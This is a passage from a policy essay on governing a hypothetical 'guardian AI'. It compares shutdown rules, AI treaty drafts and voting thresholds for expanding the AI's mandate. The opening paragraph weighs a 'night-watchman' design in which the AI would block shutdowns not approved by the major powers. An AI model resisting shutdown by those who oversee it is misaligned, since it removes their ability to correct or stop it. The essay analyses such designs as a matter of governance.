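The shutdown rule conflicts with the night-watchman proposal, in which the AI would block any shutdown that the major powers had not approved. If the AI obeyed whoever held the switch, a country planning an invasion could turn it off first. If all the powers had to agree to a shutdown, any one of them could keep a faulty guardian running. Requiring, say, three of five powers to agree would avoid both extremes, but three allies could then disable the guardian and attack the other two.

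Microsoft invited public comments for six weeks but did not give the public a vote, and it planned to use the code in training afterward. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) explains that the company also "re-engineered" its wider internal standard that year to make its requirements easier to adapt. A company needs that freedom with its own products, but in a guardian AI it would let the developer enlarge the mandate without asking the communities that live under it.

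The signatories could prevent this by making the code part of the treaty, so that the developer could not change it alone. They would also need to check that the trained model follows it. Scher and Thiergart think that after a few years of research, developers could probably get current AI systems to follow a set of agreed principles, but that this may be extremely difficult with much more capable systems.

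### What AI treaty proposals say

Recent proposals for AI treaties deal with states, not a guardian AI, but their drafters had to settle the same questions about verification, duration and exit.

The draft led by the United States and China relies heavily on inspection. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council that begins with only those two members, so either could block a search of its own territory. The test-ban treaty avoids this problem by letting a majority of its council approve an inspection. The AI draft partly compensates by letting both countries verify compliance through their own intelligence services.

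A technical body could also redefine which AI research is restricted, unless the council vetoed the change. The treaty's drafters want the definition to keep up with a fast-moving field, and they reserve changes to the treaty's basic purposes for formal amendment. Even so, the definition could widen in small steps, each taking effect by default. Whoever drafts a guardian AI's rules could reverse that default for changes to definitions that would expand its powers, so that each change lapsed unless the council approved it.

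The draft has no expiry date. The members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the council could amend the text, by consensus. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) instead recommends an agreement that would end by default after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

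Finke concedes that a fixed date is easy to verify but is little evidence that AI has become safe. Companies could prepare to resume work the day the limits ended, and lobbyists would know when to press governments. A fixed date would also expose the treaty to the kind of unrelated quarrel that ended the mission in Macedonia. Automatic expiry therefore suits the guardian's added powers better than its basic duty to stop invasions.

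The proposals also differ on how a state may leave. Finke would let a state threatened by extraordinary events leave on four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre. That would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement began catching up. Without such a country, Finke would offer no right to leave. The draft led by the United States and China requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. After it left, other members could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence.

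A guardian AI would face the same difficulty, because a community that could escape the ban on invasion by leaving would leave before it invaded. A safer right of exit would cover only powers added after the founding. A community could then refuse the guardian's new rules on water or trade but would still be bound by the original ban on attacks.

### When the limits are too tight

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they leave real threats unanswered, such as an attack with a new weapon that the guardian's mandate does not cover. The usual reply is that the guardian's principals can openly grant it the power to respond.

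This sometimes works. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons let its staff name those responsible for chemical attacks despite Russia's opposition, but only because a two-thirds vote was enough. Under the night watchman's consensus rule, Russia could have blocked the decision.

To calculate the effect of the voting rule, suppose five voters decide independently on each request. Each supports a justified new power 80 per cent of the time and an unjustified one 30 per cent of the time.

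| Votes needed | Chance of granting a justified power | Chance of granting an unjustified power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% |

Requiring unanimity almost never lets a bad request through, but it also blocks two-thirds of the good ones. Requiring four votes looks much better on these invented figures. But real powers don't vote independently. Allies vote together, and rivals may oppose each other on principle. Any two hostile powers could still cause gridlock under a four-vote rule.

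Drafters could combine the two rules. Four of the five powers could grant a new authority for ninety days, but making it permanent would require all five. The same four could not renew it, to prevent a chain of temporary grants like the American emergency over Iran. This would help against a sudden danger that passes, but not against a lasting danger that one power refuses to recognise, or an attack that unfolds in minutes, for which the guardian would need authority in advance.

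In that last case, the willing powers would have to deal with the threat themselves, as states do now. They might be poorly equipped to do so, because the guardian would have kept them from building AI systems as strong as itself. A tighter mandate would require the communities to keep more capability for themselves, which would make it harder for the guardian to prevent a rival.
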